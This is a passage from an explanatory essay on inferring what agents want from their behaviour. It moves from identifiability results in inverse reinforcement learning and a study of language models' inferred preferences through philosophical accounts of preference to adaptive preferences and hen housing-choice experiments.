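While no cars were being stolen, keeping a car meant having one at the end of the year, so no choice could have distinguished the two versions of the reward. More generally, as Cao and colleagues point out, potential shaping doesn't cover all the rewards that fit behaviour in one fixed environment. It is the other rewards that cause problems when something in the environment changes. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses mathematically how much behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward, and what happens when the observer has the wrong model of the agent.

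### Two levels of patience

Cao and colleagues study agents who usually choose the better option but sometimes a worse one, with probabilities given by the same formula as the logit model. An observer learns more from such agents, because he sees how often they choose each action as well as which one they prefer. But these probabilities still don't determine the rewards. With three states and two actions, he has six rewards to find and only three independent probabilities to find them from. In general, one unknown remains for each state, namely how much the agent expects to get from there onwards.

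Rewards are hard to recover from choices because a choice depends on both what someone gets now and what she expects later. Suppose a woman can have a biscuit now, worth *a*, or wait one step for a cake, worth *b*, with no further rewards after either. If her discount factor is 0.9 and she waits 69 percent of the time, the logit formula implies that 0.9*b* − *a* = 0.8. A biscuit worth 1 and a cake worth 2 satisfy this equation, but so do a biscuit worth 10 and a cake worth 12.

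Now suppose her brother has the same tastes but less patience. His discount factor is 0.5 and he waits half the time, so 0.5b − a = 0. The two equations have only one solution, a = 1 and b = 2.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can generally identify a reward up to an added constant by watching two agents who share it but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. Amin and Singh could recover the reward only up to a constant and a choice of units. In Cao and colleagues' setting, the observer can also determine the units if they know how random the agents' choices are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) strengthened the result by giving conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient.

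A single environment can also be enough if the agent is working towards a known deadline and its rewards don't change over time. On the last step it has no later choices to consider, so its behaviour mostly reflects immediate rewards, which the observer can use to interpret the earlier steps. This works only if the agent's actions lead to a varied enough mix of states.

In practice the observer rarely knows how patient people are. If he thinks the brother's discount factor is 0.8, he gets 0.8b − a = 0 and concludes that the biscuit is worth 6.4 and the cake 8. This answer is unique and fits all the data perfectly, but it is wrong. If somebody then offered the woman both treats at once, the observer would expect her to take the cake 83 percent of the time, but she would take it only 73 percent of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found the same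 problem in a small test environment with two experts. Almost any guess about their discount factors led to a reward that reproduced their behaviour, and about 40 percent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

### A want and a defect that cancel out

The methods so far assume that the agent either pursues its reward well or makes random mistakes of a known kind. But people also forget things, plan too few steps ahead and give in to temptation, often in the same way each time. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing in advance how someone reasons.

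They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. They then assume that the observer knows her complete policy, meaning what she would do in every state, which no real observer could know. He only has to divide the policy into a reward and a planner. Every division in the table below produces exactly the same behaviour from the office worker.

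| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| She wants coffee | Always finds the best way to get what she wants |
| She wants to avoid coffee | Always finds the worst way to get what she wants |
| She wants nothing | Follows a fixed routine whatever she wants |
| At each moment, she wants to do exactly what she does | Takes the largest immediate reward |
| At each moment, she wants *not* to do what she does | Takes the smallest immediate reward |

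The explanation in the second row fits anybody's behaviour. If a reward R and a planner p fit what a person does, then the opposite reward, −R, fits equally well with a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, because the two reversals cancel. Observing the person in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone who wants to avoid coffee but always plans as badly as possible will go to the coffee wherever the experimenter puts it.

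Simplicity doesn't single out the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Anyone who has a reward and a planner can compute the policy from them, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three rows come close to this minimum, because a programmer can build each of them from the policy with a few extra lines. The reversed pair needs only a couple more minus signs than the original, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

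A realistic account of the person is probably longer than any of the last three rows. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price she is willing to pay, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. If an observer halves an account's probability for each extra bit of program, an account 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of the other's weight.

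This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account can be written as a single character. They reply that any reasonable language can express a minus sign or a fixed routine briefly, which seems right. The argument about reversed pairs is therefore very hard to dispute, while the claim that the true account is much longer than the routine is plausible but less certain.

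An observer who only wants to predict what the office worker will do doesn't need to know which row is correct, because every row predicts the same behaviour. Someone who wants to help her does need to know, because a colleague who believes the first row will bring her coffee, while one who believes the second will pour it away.

### Assumptions about how people reason

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't provide. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

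The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the possibility that someone reliably chooses what they least want. But it treats mistakes as random, and Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed in 2015 that it can fail when people repeat the same mistake. Their method infers particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, together with the preferences.

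Suppose the office worker can reach a coffee machine in 2 steps by a short passage. A longer passage goes past a second coffee machine after 3 steps and reaches a library after 5. Every day she takes the longer passage and stops at the second coffee machine. If she wanted coffee, she should have taken the short passage, and if she wanted the library, she should have kept walking. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor has to treat one of these choices as a mistake, even though she makes it every day.

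A known bias explains both choices. Suppose she divides the value of anything by one plus the number of steps to it, and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. If coffee is worth 6 and the library 15, then at the start the library counts for 15/6 = 2.5 and the nearest coffee for 6/3 = 2, so she sets off for the library. At the coffee machine, the coffee counts for 6 and the library, 2 steps further on, for 15/3 = 5, so she takes the coffee. More generally, if she has this bias, her two choices imply that the library is worth between two and three times as much to her as coffee.

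This is much more informative, but the observer has assumed that her impatience is a defect in how she tries to get to the library. Her walks also fit the explanation that her impatience is part of what she wants, because she really does like coffee best when it's in front of her.

Other researchers assume less about which biases people have. Some start with a flexible, noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider a promising first try. Another idea is that many apparent biases are good ways to use limited time and memory. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could help in theory but would be extremely difficult to apply. They also think it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

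*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates language models' preferences and decision errors together. The models played three games in which what is good for one player can be bad for the group or the environment, including a public goods game, the kind the Zurich students played. A model that takes too much from a shared resource may value only its own payoff, or it may fail to look beyond the current round. The researchers therefore fitted weights on four outcomes (the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment) along with several possible defects, including discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random.

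Fitting both together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in the others, whereas preferences measured with 15 standard tests from behavioural research did not do so consistently. Unlike people who study humans, the researchers could compare the priorities they inferred with ones they had assigned, because they had instructed the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The broad priorities matched, with differences that varied by model and game.

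This is encouraging evidence that the estimates capture something stable. It doesn't overturn the earlier argument, because the list of permitted defects is an assumption about how the models reason. Better predictions can't confirm that assumption, since a reversed reward with a reversed planner would have predicted every choice equally well. The comparison with the instructions is more helpful, but a mismatch could mean either that the model didn't follow its instructions or that the method inferred the wrong reward from its choices.

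### Knowing the goal and still not the choice

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that it reasons perfectly, may still be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new, because the observer doesn't know what the agent believes would happen there. They assume that the agent picks whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that it is grounded, meaning that it is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where it learned. They also assume that the observer can see those effects and knows how much utility each outcome brings.

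In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has exact figures for how often patients recover with each treatment and how recovery is associated with good or poor blood pressure. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two models the system might have, with five equally common types of patient that nobody can tell apart in advance.

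| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Treatments that work without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B | B | B |
| 2 | poor | B | neither | A |
| 3 | poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | B | A |

Without the drug, B cures three types out of five and A cures two, so the system prescribes B under either model. With the drug, B would succeed 80 percent of the time and A 20 percent under the first model. Under the second, B would succeed 40 percent of the time and A 80 percent, so the system would switch to A. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, who have good blood pressure anyway, but different ones for types 2, 3 and 5, whom the system has never seen with good blood pressure. An observer who only watches the system treat patients without the drug therefore can't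 tell which model it has.

He can still work out limits. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 percent of patients, and B cures all of them, so with the drug B's success rate must be between 40 and 100 percent. A cures only type 4, so its rate must be between 20 and 80 percent. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out a treatment exactly when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another. When the system has no further information about the patient, the condition for ruling out A is

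p × b > p × a + (1 − p),

where p is the share of patients who naturally have good blood pressure, and b and a are the shares of those patients whom B and A cure. (For simplicity, this takes p to be the same under both treatments, as it is here.) The observer assumes that B fails for everybody else and that A cures them all. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so he can't rule out A, and he can't rule out B either. With the same cure rates, he could rule out A if more than two thirds of patients had good blood pressure to begin with. Prediction is safest when the new situation resembles what the agent has often met before.

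The limits get tighter if the agent has also learned in other environments where some of the same changes occurred. Amin and Singh used the same remedy for rewards, although here the reward was already known. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data he has.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. Let the gap be B's success rate minus A's, according to the system's beliefs. In the example it could be as low as −0.4, or 40 percentage points in favour of A. If the system's beliefs about its training environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the gap could be as low as −0.55. The system may also be pursuing something other than recovery as the hospital records it, such as its own measure of health. If that measure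 counts a recovered patient as healthy at least 90 percent of the time, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value, and he can learn nothing from the hospital's records about which treatment the system will choose.

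## Whether a preference is more than a pattern of choice

An observer who knew everything the office worker would ever do still couldn't tell whether she wants coffee, or wants to avoid it and always plans badly. On one view, a preference is just a pattern in what someone does and would do, so two accounts that predict the same choices in every situation differ only in wording, and the observer has nothing left to find out. On the opposing view, her wanting coffee is part of what makes her turn left, so an account can predict every turn and still be wrong about the cause.

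Beck discusses a case of Francesco Guala's in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony gives nothing because he expects nobody else to give, and he is sorry that there won't be a fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else gave. Almost everyone would agree that the two men want different things, but philosophers disagree about what makes this true.

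### Patterns of choice

Behaviourists say that Tony and Vince differ in what they would choose if the neighbours gave. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an austere version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) divide the view into two claims, that economists should test their theories only against people's choices and that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices. They reject both. They argue that scientists keep finding ways to observe new things, so economists have no reason to permanently limit what counts as evidence. They also argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived.

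Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, defends only the claim about content, and only for economists' models. He argues that when an economist writes that Eve weakly prefers lobster to steak, this is shorthand for saying that in at least one circumstance Eve would choose lobster when she could have had steak. ("Weakly" allows for indifference.) He compares this to a map that marks motorways with blue lines. Economists can use the shorthand without believing that ordinary preferences are patterns of choice, just as people can use the map without believing that motorways are blue lines.

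Clarke also shows that a model of choices can draw on other evidence. He imagines researchers who spend a year offering people bundles of *x* cans of Coke and *y* cans of Pepsi. Each person turns out to choose whichever bundle has the higher value of

α ln *x* + (1 − α) ln *y*,

where α is 2/3 for Conor and 1/4 for Rose. Given a choice between four Cokes with one Pepsi and two Cokes with three Pepsis, Conor takes the four Cokes and Rose takes the three Pepsis. The researchers then discover that they can predict a person's α from how her skin responds electrically when she drinks a Coke, which is much quicker than a year of trials. So a measurement of skin can support or undermine a model that is only about choices. But if a psychologist found that people rarely choose what they most desire, this wouldn't count against the model, which makes no claim about desire.

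This partly answers Beck's complaint that a behaviourist can't easily explain why Tony's regret is evidence that he would give if others did. If the behaviourist has seen such cases before, she can reasonably reply that people who regretted the lack of a fair have usually given when their neighbours did. But someone who thinks Tony regrets the lack of a fair because he wants one would expect him to give if others did, even without earlier cases.

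A behaviourist also has to decide whether to count only actual choices. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) notes that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, he has no preference. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, he prefers toast, but by the same reasoning he also prefers bran flakes. Counting what he would choose is much more plausible. But Hausman argues that this attributes to him a disposition to take the toast if he *believed* both were on offer, and that such a disposition is already a mental state.

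Thoma allows beliefs into the description of the options but still thinks the preference itself is behavioural. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2020), she argues that this is the right reading even for people who want everyday psychological explanations, because everyday desires are much less detailed than the preferences in economists' models. Hausman replies that choices are no more detailed than everyday desires. An economist who had watched Thoma's coffee drinker for weeks, and knew that she drinks tea before important meetings, would still be surprised when she drank tea for a sore throat.

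### States that cause choices

For mentalists, a preference is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, causes choices. Dietrich and List compare mental states to electrons, which physicists can't observe directly either. They point out that psychologists and linguists largely gave up behaviourism after Noam Chomsky criticised it in 1959. Children learning to talk hardly ever make certain mistakes that random trial and error would produce, which suggests that something in their minds guides them. Dietrich and List think that beliefs and preferences are the right level at which to explain choices and that an account of neurons can't replace them, so they don't conclude that economists should study brains.

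Hausman defines a preference more specifically, as a total subjective comparative evaluation. By "subjective" he means that it ranks things as the person understands them, and by "total" that it includes everything that affects her choice apart from her beliefs and what she is able to do. If she thinks the steak would taste better but orders the salad because she feels sorry for cows, she prefers the salad in this sense. He admits that most people use the word differently, since they often talk of doing their duty *against* their preferences.

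Mentalists can also explain choices by preferences between outcomes that no one can bring about alone, such as Darcy's preference for marriage. A voter cannot choose the winner alone, but her preference about who wins explains her vote. Her past votes help an observer predict how she will choose between two new candidates only if those votes are evidence of which policies and personalities she likes.

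Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role: what produces it, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads someone to do. A mousetrap can use a spring or glue as long as it catches mice, and a preference for coffee could likewise be a different process in different people. One practical argument for behaviourism is that it lets economists ignore the details of psychology and apply one theory to many kinds of agent. Beck replies that functionalists can ignore those details too, as long as something in the agent plays the causal role of a preference.

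One difficulty for functionalists is deciding which theory describes the role a preference plays. If it is everyday psychology, Thoma's point about detail applies. Beck would use economic theory instead. Vredenburgh raises another difficulty, that functionalists may have to attribute minds to things that don't seem to have them. Some functionalists accept this for organised groups. Hausman avoids the problem by restricting his account to humans, and concedes to Guala that committees, animals and robots may have preferences that work differently.

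Interpretivists start from the whole of someone's conduct. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must work out what a person believes, wants and means by her words all at once, and can do so only by assuming she is mostly consistent and right. The lecture slides *what are preferences* quote his comparison with decision theory, in which probabilities and values are "interrelated constructs" of one theory. Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

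For an interpretivist, Tony wants the fair if the best overall account of his actions, remarks and regret includes that want. If two accounts are equally good, there may be no fact about which is right. An interpretivist can also dismiss the claim that the office worker hates coffee and always plans badly, because it makes everything she does look senseless and a much more sensible account is available. A mentalist may agree that the claim is absurd, but must explain why the account that makes the most sense of her actions is also likely to be true.

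### Explaining a choice by itself

A man orders falafel and, when asked why, says he preferred it to the kebab. If preferring falafel just is choosing it, he has said that he chose it because he chose it. According to the argument from causality, a preference must be something other than the choice, because economists often use preferences to explain choices and nothing can cause itself. Ken Binmore accepts that preferences as he defines them don't explain choices, but most people who use the word expect them to.

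Vredenburgh has offered behaviourists two defences. One, in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019), adopts a theory on which explaining something means bringing it under a pattern that covers many other things. If 200 of a shopper's purchases fit one ranking, the ranking explains them by unifying them, even if it is only a summary of what she buys. This is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that explaining a choice means saying what caused it. The theory also has a well-known problem with the direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, even though a surveyor can calculate either one from the other.

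Her other reply, in the 2023 paper, is that behavioural dispositions are causes. She uses Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, with dogs and cats living on a grid. A dog with a threshold of 40 percent stays where it is if at least 40 percent of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets the threshold. Suppose this dog has eight neighbours, four of them dogs. If one of those four leaves and a cat takes its place, only 37.5 percent of the neighbours are dogs, so this dog leaves too. Vredenburgh reports that when the two groups are about the same size and share a threshold, a threshold below a third leaves the animals randomly mixed, while a higher one produces segregation.

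The model doesn't include why anyone moves. Some dogs might hate cats, and others might be happy among cats as long as they have a few dogs nearby. Changing the threshold changes whether the town becomes segregated, which is enough to make the threshold a cause on the theory of causation Vredenburgh adopts. She thinks the threshold can even explain the segregation better than the motives do, because the town would end up segregated whichever motives the animals had.

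She adds that the surroundings sometimes matter much more than anyone's psychology. Herbert Simon described an ant whose complicated path across a beach reflects the shape of the sand more than anything in the ant. Similarly, a firm in a competitive market may have to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers care about.

Beck answers the causal reply in the form that Vredenburgh suggested in her earlier work. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and would also choose a coin toss for a chance of coffee over a coin toss for a chance of tea. If her first choice caused the second, changing the first and nothing else should change the second. But if somebody pushed her hand towards the tea, she would still pick the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, he would have to change something behind them, such as how much she likes coffee. A behaviourist could insist that changing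 a choice always means changing what lies behind it, but Beck then asks how this view differs from functionalism.

This argument is convincing against anyone who identifies a preference with particular choices. It is less convincing against Vredenburgh's later version, because a threshold isn't a single choice, and changing a dog's threshold changes what it would do in every neighbourhood. But the ways she suggests to change a threshold, such as rewarding the agent or implanting a new belief or desire, all work by changing something inside the agent. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether a disposition that many different inner states could produce should itself count as mental, and the answer doesn't affect predictions of where the dogs will live.

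Mentalist explanations also have limits. On Hausman's definition, "he preferred it" covers every influence on the man's order except his beliefs and constraints, so it explains very little by itself. Hausman therefore connects preferences between actions with preferences between their results. For example, the man wants to avoid meat and believes that the falafel contains none. Beck thinks that economists explain single choices poorly and large sets of choices better, because a ranking that fits a whole set rules out many of the processes that might have produced those choices. Vredenburgh also grants that a person's reasons often explain a single choice better than her dispositions do.

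### Silent in every room

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Philosophers say the foam masks the glass's disposition to break, meaning it stops the disposition from showing without removing it.

Ruth goes to a school meeting and wants to speak against closing the library, but her throat closes each time she is about to begin. The same thing would happen among friends or in any other setting. Paul, sitting next to her, has no opinion about the library and would also stay silent anywhere. If wanting to speak were the same as being disposed to speak when given the chance, neither of them would want to speak.

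A behaviourist can fairly object that speaking in rooms is only a small part of what people do. Ruth rehearses on the bus, writes to the head teacher and pays for a course in public speaking. Paul does none of these things, so the whole pattern of their possible behaviour does distinguish them. But paying for a course is evidence that Ruth wants to speak only because people take steps they believe will help them get what they want. The observer is therefore using a theory of how wants and beliefs work together, as the mentalist said he would have to.

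The behaviourist might say instead that Ruth wants to speak because she would do so if she didn't freeze. Suppose a doctor gives her a pill and she speaks. If the pill makes everybody talkative, Paul will speak too, so the test works only if the pill removes the freezing without changing what people want. It seems hard to specify such a pill by listing choices. Clarke acknowledges a similar limit in his definition. It excludes circumstances so far-fetched that Eve's everyday preferences would be different in them, so it can't reduce those preferences to choices.

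Fear can be part of a person's preference, because avoiding embarrassment can be one of the things she wants. Suppose another parent, Helen, values speaking at 5 and avoiding the embarrassment at 8. She stays silent, and in Hausman's sense she prefers silence, because her fear is already part of the ranking. If a donor promised the library a gift worth 4 to her on condition that she spoke, she would speak, because she would then be better off by 1. Ruth wouldn't speak for any gift, because her fear limits what she can do, so she can rank speaking first and still say nothing.

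Clarke describes a similar case in the opposite direction. Adam sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively instead of renting films, although he strongly prefers films, has no use for the kitchenware and gets no pleasure from it. An economist might predict his shopping accurately by assuming that he prefers kitchenware more strongly than he does. Clarke advises her to accept this model for predicting what Adam buys but to reject it as a description of his mind. A model on which Ruth prefers silence would likewise be adequate for predicting how long the meeting will last.

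When something masks a person's preference, it usually hides only some of the behaviour the preference would produce, and her other behaviour reveals it. But in *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines weather watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that have thoughts and hopes about the weather but no disposition to behave in any way. One of them might hope for rain and be disappointed when the sun comes out. If such a creature is possible, wanting something can't be the same as being disposed to act.

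An interpretivist could ask what makes this a hope for rain rather than a dread of it, when nobody could ever tell the two apart by the creature's conduct. A mentalist can point to the creature's disappointment. This seems reasonable, since people often know they are disappointed before they have done anything about it, but it assumes that feelings can have a definite object without any connection to action, which the interpretivist will deny. Ruth's case doesn't need that assumption, and it is enough to show that someone can want to do something she wouldn't do in any situation she could actually be in.

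### What conditional revealed preference needs

Conditional revealed preference can accommodate Ruth because it treats her preference as one part of a larger model, which can also include the freezing. Such a model predicts her silence in every room as well as the rehearsals and the course. An observer can use these predictions to test a claim about what she wants, even if the claim isn't only about what she would do.

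The positions differ over what would make such a model right.

| Position | What makes it true that Ruth wants to speak | If two models agree about everything she would do |
|---|---|---|
| Gul and Pesendorfer's behaviourism | Only patterns in her choices | They have the same content |
| Clarke's shorthand | In an economist's model, only what she would choose | They are equivalent for predicting choices, but one may describe her mind better |
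| Hausman's mentalism | She ranks speaking above silence | One may be right about her ranking and the other wrong |
| Functionalism | She is in a state with the causal role of that want | One may be right about the causes and the other wrong |
| Interpretivism | The best overall account of her includes that want | The one that makes better sense of her is right, and there may be a tie |

Functionalists can most easily accept the idea of a preference as a working part, since it is close to their own definition. Interpretivists can treat the larger model as their interpretation of Ruth. Mentalists can use the model too, if the part called "preference" corresponds to something in her mind. An economist who follows Clarke can use it just to predict choices. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the demand for predictions, but they would treat the model's beliefs and limitations as notation and wouldn't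 accept Ruth's regret after the meeting as evidence for the model.

So conditional revealed preference doesn't depend on any one of these views, but it does require facts about what people would do in situations that haven't occurred. This excludes the view that a preference is just a record of past choices. An observer choosing between models that make the same predictions can also ask how well each fits how people ordinarily talk about wants. The test can't show what a weather watcher hopes for, because "it hopes for rain" and "it hopes for sun" predict the same behaviour in every situation.

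## Which situations count towards what someone really wants

Ruth would stay silent in any room, but most people are less consistent. They set an alarm for six, then switch it off and go back to sleep, or they lose interest in a job when someone else gets it. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation would still have to decide which situations count towards what that person really wants.

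### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them sour and walks away. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox in *Sour grapes* (1983) to question utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it gives people what they want. By their measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his not wanting them would be a strange reason to keep them from him.

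Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has formed or changed because someone's options were narrow. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he means a change people don't notice, which relieves the pain of wanting something they can't get. He distinguishes it from learning by asking whether the preference would reverse if the old options came back. Suppose a woman who likes village life has to move to the city for work, and after five years she prefers the city. If she would stop preferring it as soon as she could live in the village again, her preference was adaptive. If she would still choose the city, she has probably learned something about city life.

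Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes several changes that people tend to confuse. Four of them could explain why the fox walks away today, but they would lead to different behaviour later.

| Why the fox walks away | He can reach the grapes | He can reach them and knows they're sweet | He can reach them and has his confidence back |
|---|---|---|---|
| He still wants them, but has a habit of running them down | eats | eats | eats |
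| He has convinced himself that they're sour | leaves | eats | leaves |
| He has learned that trying is useless | leaves | leaves | eats |
| He has stopped wanting grapes | leaves | leaves | leaves |

Only the fox in the last row now wants something different. The others still want sweet grapes, but a mood, a false belief or a loss of hope keeps them from acting on that desire.

Breakey defends the fox in the last row. Someone who keeps wanting what she can't have stays disappointed and spends time and effort on it that she could use elsewhere. Most adults have stopped wishing they could fly, and nobody thinks they have lost anything by it. Elster makes an exception for people who reshape their wants on purpose, as the Stoics tried to do. Breakey replies that a lot of ordinary adaptation is at least partly deliberate, as when someone burns an old lover's photographs.

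He also argues that a bad origin doesn't cancel a preference. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from it. She is now free of them and loves the game, so a ban on tennis would be a loss to her. The philosopher Donald Bruckner therefore proposes to ask whether someone would endorse her preference if she examined it, however she came by it. This test gives a sensible answer about Amy, but it is less reassuring about someone who has never seen an alternative, because that lack of alternatives may explain both why she has the preference and why she endorses it.

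### Asking for little

That worry is why the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum emphasized adaptation. Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time learn to ask for little, so a government that measures success by satisfaction will think they are doing well. He often cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with under 3 percent of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

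Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, holds that anyone who defends universal norms has to distinguish among people's actual desires. She describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no safe water and didn't think of this as a wrong. After a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with other people's, they began to demand clean water from local officials. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people ask for them.

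Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development, accepts that some preferences are harmful adaptations to bad conditions but warns against identifying them too readily. A poor woman who gives her husband most of the dinner may have worked out that the family will starve if he is too weak to dig, while an outsider may decide that she has learned to think she deserves less. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader sets three conditions for calling a preference adaptive in this harmful sense. The preference has to be inconsistent with basic flourishing, it has to have formed in conditions that make flourishing difficult, and we must believe that the person might give it up if she thought it over and lived in better conditions. The last condition relies on a prediction, which can be wrong.

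*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* would narrow the idea further. It describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and sees marriage to a man with a secure income as the girl's only chance of survival. The lack of food is enough to explain the mother's choice, though some writers class it as an adaptive preference because it seems to perpetuate the family's oppression. If someone gave the family food and the mother called off the wedding, she would be acting on the same wants as before.

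In a similar case from Edelman, Janet takes a miserable job because otherwise her children won't eat. Edelman suggests counting only choices that express a person's values, and to tell whether Janet's does, he would ask how she looked for work. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, she would have considered a wide variety of them. If she was desperate for any job that paid, she would have considered fewer options, and Edelman would give her choice less weight. He adds that an interviewer could ask her whether she wishes her situation had been different.

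That last question is a good one, but discounting Janet's choice seems wrong. Her choice clearly shows that she would rather have the job than let her children go hungry, and an official who ignored it might close the company down. But it doesn't show that she would keep the job if she could feed them another way.

### Hens and the housing they know

Hens are a simpler case for testing how experience affects choice, because they don't try to please an interviewer and experimenters can control what they have lived through. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, trace preference testing to a 1965 British inquiry into farm animals by the Brambell Committee. The committee criticised fine hexagonal chicken wire as a cage floor because it thought hens' feet were badly suited to gripping it. Hughes and Black (1973) tested hens' preferences by giving each cage two sections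 with different floors and recording where the birds spent their time. The hens had no strong preferences, but overall they leaned towards the chicken wire.

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) let hens move freely between a battery cage and a larger pen for 12 hours, and they showed no preference. She thought the pen, also indoors, might not have seemed different enough from the cage. She then used a T-shaped maze in which one turn led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run. Hens that had been living outdoors consistently chose the run, while those that had been living in cages tended to choose the cage at first.

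The caged hens' first reaction more likely came from wariness of a place they didn't know than from a settled taste for cages. Fraser and Matthews point out that a few minutes in the run was enough to overcome it, and a settled taste would probably have lasted longer. An observer who saw only the first reaction would think that the caged hens had come to want cages. A later review, *Why Do Hens Pile?*, reports the result in roughly that way, with each group preferring the housing it grew up in.

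Their earlier housing also mattered less for some choices than for others. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens preferred a large cage to a small one and grass to wire, and would take a small cage with grass over a large one with wire. Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens* reports that a test of this choice with 16 birds found no significant difference between those from cages and those from outdoors, though such a small test could easily have missed one.

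Other animals take longer to change. Sows familiar with concrete floors strongly preferred them to metal and plastic ones, and this preference weakened only after they had lived with all three for several weeks. It is harder to say here whether the sows always wanted a floor they could walk on safely and slowly learned that the others were safe, or whether their taste in floors changed. Either way, an experimenter who tested them for one afternoon would have chosen concrete for them.

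There is also evidence that a want can survive when an animal has no chance to act on it. Nicol (2023), in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, recalls keeping hens confined for one or two months and then letting them out. They moved far more than usual, as if the urge to stretch and flap had been building up. Egg producers used to argue that caged hens probably adapted to having little space, but this increase in movement would be hard to explain if the hens had stopped wanting to move.

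Even a well-informed choice is not always a safe guide to an animal's welfare. Fraser and Matthews note that fish swim away from water containing copper but generally not from phenol, even at levels that kill them, presumably because they can't detect it. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poison with a distinctive flavour, but not one they can recognise only by its colour. Fraser and Matthews suggest relying on the kinds of choices that the species evolved to make and the individual is used to making.

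So far, experience has helped observers find a want that was already there. In Srivastava and Schrater's *Learning What to Want* (2015), experience creates the want. They model someone who remembers which options were acceptable in which contexts, and who judges a new menu by the contexts it resembles. Suppose coffee has been acceptable to a woman 90 percent of the time at the office and 20 percent of the time at home, and she has come across it equally often in both. If a café's menu makes the office three times as relevant as home, the model rates coffee at

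¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.725.

If the menu makes home three times as relevant, the rating falls to 0.375. Neither figure is closer to her real opinion of coffee, because in this model she has no opinion independent of her memories and the menu.

### The phone in bed

Sometimes a person wants different things at different times of the same day. Many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. In *Digital Addiction* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song investigated why with a randomised experiment. They paid some people to use social media less for a limited period, and they let some people set limits on their own future screen time.

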